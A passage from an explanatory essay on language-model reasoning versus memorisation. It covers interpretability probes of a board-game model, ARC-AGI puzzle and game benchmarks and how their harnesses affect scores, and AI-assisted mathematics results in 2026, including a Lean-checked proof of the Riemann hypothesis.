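To see what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. They measured how clearly different kinds of board separated along the main axis of a two-dimensional map. In the middle of the best model, the separation by stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330 on their scale. The separation by strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, rose only from 82 to 194. For boards that are mirror images or rotations of one another,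 it fell from 26 to 12.

Nagar and Tan conclude that the models had mainly learned to make better use of what the prompt already states. That is plausible for models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but the map shows only what dominates their internal activity, so it could miss strategic information that is present and useful but doesn't stand out on one axis.

Their other results do not suggest simple recall. When they left all mirror images and rotations of the test boards out of training, the models learned almost as well, so seeing these near copies gave little advantage. But the models chose matching moves on mirrored or rotated boards only about 57% of the time. The models had learned something that works on new boards without learning that a board is equivalent to its mirror images and rotations.

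### Remembering how to do something

Most reasoning uses memory, so it is misleading to treat reasoning and memorisation as alternatives. A student solving a new long division problem remembers the procedure and the multiplication table, but does more than recite them. The documents Ruis and colleagues examined suggest that language models also remember methods and apply them to new numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a new goal, and contrast it with imitating steps from the training data. A model that applies remembered steps to a new problem does both. An essay in Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another. A test score can't settle whether a model meets that definition, because it depends on how the model reached its answer.

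The distinction between reasoning and recall still matters for predicting where a model will fail, but it is more useful to ask how widely a stored method applies and how often the model makes mistakes when using it. The chess transformer can move the pieces correctly on almost any board, but it depends on familiar boards to choose good moves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can reason about invented facts, but it makes somewhat more errors than with real ones. In the Tower of Hanoi failures, the models seem to carry out a known method unreliably.

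Critics have a stronger case when they question whether a model can find a method it has not stored. Changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't test this, because the old method still works. Gray's transformer found something missing from its data, but only through further training. The closest evidence so far comes from Sun and colleagues' mathematics problems, where a fairly small model kept using the method it had practised even when a better one was available. A stronger test would use problems whose rule the solver has to discover, or problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

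## Unseen puzzles and unsolved mathematics

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues concluded that the best AI models could still reason only within what their knowledge covered. By the end of November, several models had almost completely mastered a set of games whose rules and goals they had to discover, and a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The models cannot have memorised solutions to hidden games or open problems, though they may have assembled the solutions from familiar parts.

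### What the three ARC-AGI tests ask

ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 are the sets of grid puzzles that the small recursive networks trained on. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule, such as filling every closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours at each step, along with a list of permitted actions. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and gets no points along the way. By experimenting, a player might find that one action moves a blue square and that the level ends when the square reaches a certain corner. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people took when they first played it. A model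 scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so trying actions at random until something works lowers the score.

ARC Prize publishes some puzzles and hides the rest. Competitors submit programs that run offline on private puzzles, which best protects against recall of answers seen in training. Commercial models run on their developers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send them the puzzles and keeps a separate "semi-private" set for these tests.

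Hiding the puzzles does not stop developers from training models on similar ones. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, every concept that the evaluation puzzles require also appears in the public training puzzles. Chollet and colleagues warned of new forms of contamination in which models have learned about the benchmark itself. One sign was that models correctly matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours without being given the code. This suggests that the training data included ARC puzzles, but not that it included any hidden answers. Training on ARC puzzles would still give a model an advantage, because it would learn what kinds of rule to expect.

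Scores on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have nevertheless risen sharply. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24%, according to ARC Prize. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% target. Small networks trained from scratch remain well behind. One with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard.

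### From 8% to 100% on the games

Skill at the grid puzzles did not carry over to the games at first. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but its strongest version, Sol, scored only 7.78% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. That was still far above the best score at the launch in March, 0.51%.

The low score puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the harness. One setting keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves. The other, compaction, shortens the older part of a long conversation, much like the summaries in Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiment. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels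 with both settings on.

ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The standard one lets the model keep notes that it chooses to write. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's reasoning state between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
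|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

More reasoning per move made the whole test cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves. It raised the score by 24 points with the standard harness but barely changed it with the adapter. This may be because a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game from its notes at every move, and extra reasoning helps it write and use those notes.

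Other developers' models soon reached similar scores. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Faisal, in percent:

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
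| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

ARC Prize does not say in its list of results which harness produced the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but the other models' scores on that list match their scores with the adapter. The harness also changes the ranking, as GPT-6.2 Astra scores about two points more than Claude Fable 5.2 with the adapter but about eleven points less with the standard harness.

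### How much of the score belongs to the model

Astra had the same weights in both tests, so training does not explain the gap of more than 35 points. It could already work out the rules of nearly every game, but with the standard harness it often could not make full use of them. A human player remembers the reasoning behind the last move, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it tests every developer's model under the same conditions.

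A harness can also supply part of the method. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan moves. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 95.35% without changing its weights. The higher figure is slightly inflated, because any game that scored below 80 got a second run with more reasoning, and the better score counted. People told the model how to investigate, but it still had to find the rules of each game.

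Two months later, Astra did something similar without being told to. ARC Prize observed that it turned the games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Extra structure can even make performance worse. Tufa Labs won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize from ARC Prize (2026) with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote and ran Python, and it found that hand-made tools made the model worse.

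The harness explains only part of the rise. Three times Sol's public score would be only 40%, far below what Astra achieved with much the same settings. The games also require something more than the grid puzzles do, as results from smaller models show. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. A good score on the games does not require one of the largest commercial models, though, since the best entry in the December competition, also from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on them and can run offline.

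### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem is a stricter test than a hidden puzzle, provided it really is unsolved. Many early AI "solutions" to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were answers the models had found in existing papers. That changed during 2026. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reports that the model produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, without serious mathematical input from him.

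Successes alone don't show how often models fail. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described the results up to April as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He thought the models were very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones.

In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gowers (2026) discusses two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* One of the two solutions was the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo. It is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as desired.

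The other result concerns colourings. If every two of $n$ points are joined by a line in one of $k$ colours, and $n is large enough, some three points must form a triangle of a single colour. The smallest such $n$ is 6 for two colours and 17 for three. The new result is that the smallest $n$ grows faster than $c^k$ for any fixed $c$. Gowers had not necessarily expected to live to see this problem solved.

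In October, OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The new algorithm takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Anthropic had its own refutation, and reported that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

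People contributed very little to many of the October results. OpenAI released 377 of them, most produced from a single prompt each, according to reporting that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$. A standard estimate of it is $\mathrm{Li}(x) = \int_2^x dt/\ln t$. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for some constant $C$ and every $x \ge 2$,

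$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

When $x$ is a trillion, $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$ is about 28 million, less than a thousandth of the 37.6 billion primes up to $x$. The original form of the hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function, which are complex numbers, all have real part 1/2.

Anthropic's first attempt, in August, did not produce a proof. Claude extended earlier results about the zeros, and Anthropic presented this as taking mathematicians' ideas further. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and that 60 copies of it checked the work, while people offered little more than encouragement. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for those methods to prove the hypothesis itself.

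The successful proof took a different route, and an expert was closely involved. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20 after months of work with Claude. According to the account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge set out to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him, in Alpöge's words.

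The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis about functions instead of whole numbers, and one of Claude's steps solved a difficulty in adapting it. Stepanov's argument uses derivatives to count how many times a function vanishes at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed that the chain should have $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum of length $X$.

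The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every deduction. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools compared the theorem with a statement of the hypothesis already vetted by experts, and several independent programs checked the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news's *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the code also proves the generalised hypothesis, which covers primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

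These checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but not why. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expects extracting the ideas to take some time.

### Do the models favour counterexamples?

In August, Gowers considered a popular theory that language models are especially good at finding counterexamples. Most of the famous results up to then fitted it, including the non-sofic group and the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture. That conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. One map that has such a determinant and sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it.

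Gowers argues that the theory first needs a definition of a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Denying this means claiming that, for every $N$, some larger odd number is not such a sum. Vinogradov's theorem provides an $N$ for which that claim fails, so $N$ is formally a counterexample, though nobody would call it one. The hard part was proving something about every odd number beyond $N$, rather than finding $N$ itself. Gowers thinks the definition should depend on which object in the statement the mathematician has to work on.

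The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a mixed case by this standard. It required finding one fast algorithm, which is like searching for a counterexample, and also proving that the algorithm is fast and correct on every input. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit the theory at all, because the result is a proof that there is no counterexample, which would have been a nontrivial zero off the critical line. Gowers had already noted that models could prove difficult statements, and he expected any account of their abilities to become outdated quickly.

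He also doubted that the models surpassed people in every part of mathematics, because models that fast would then have produced a flood of results. OpenAI's 377 results two months later look more like one, but they do not show that models are good at every kind of problem.

### Recombination, checking and invention

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which appeared before the Riemann proof, divides the AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. On this view, the models recombine what mathematicians already know on a scale that no person can match. The November results partly support this. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses the full power of modern number theory. He also describes an AI-assisted proof, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down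 in finite time. The proof computes an approximate solution and then shows that an exact one lies close to it, an approach that experts had thought might work.

Recombination on this scale is still far beyond what the small transformers in earlier experiments could do with two stored facts. People also do much of their mathematics this way, so recombination alone does not distinguish the models' reasoning from human reasoning. The recombination view would be more informative if its supporters named in advance a problem that it implies the models cannot solve. The Riemann hypothesis came close to being such a problem. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that one could suspect the problems AI solved earlier were famous ones that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before anyone knew whether AI could solve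 it.

Another explanation is that the models are strongest where their answers can be checked. A model can then fail often and keep trying, as Claude did with 650 ideas in August. Checkable answers also provide the rewards that reinforcement learning needs. This probably explains much of the progress in mathematics, but a proof checker only rejects wrong arguments and gives little help in finding the right one. Repeated guessing also cannot explain the ARC-AGI-3 scores, because every wasted action counts against the model.

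According to Faisal, ARC Prize accepts that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, but believes models still fall short when a task requires a new idea. It plans to test this with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The record so far gives some support to ARC Prize's view, since people posed all of these problems and Alpöge chose the setting where the Riemann proof began.

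The proof itself may turn out to be evidence against the claim. Alpöge calls one of its two original ideas "new and shocking", but does not make clear how much of that idea came from Claude. Claude also suggested the length of the chain. Mathematicians cannot yet judge how inventive these steps were, because they have only begun to understand the argument. ARC-AGI-4 may not settle the matter either. If people have to be able to solve its tasks, as they can in ARC-AGI-3, a high score will show that a model can find ideas that are new to it, but not that it can find ideas that are new to everyone.
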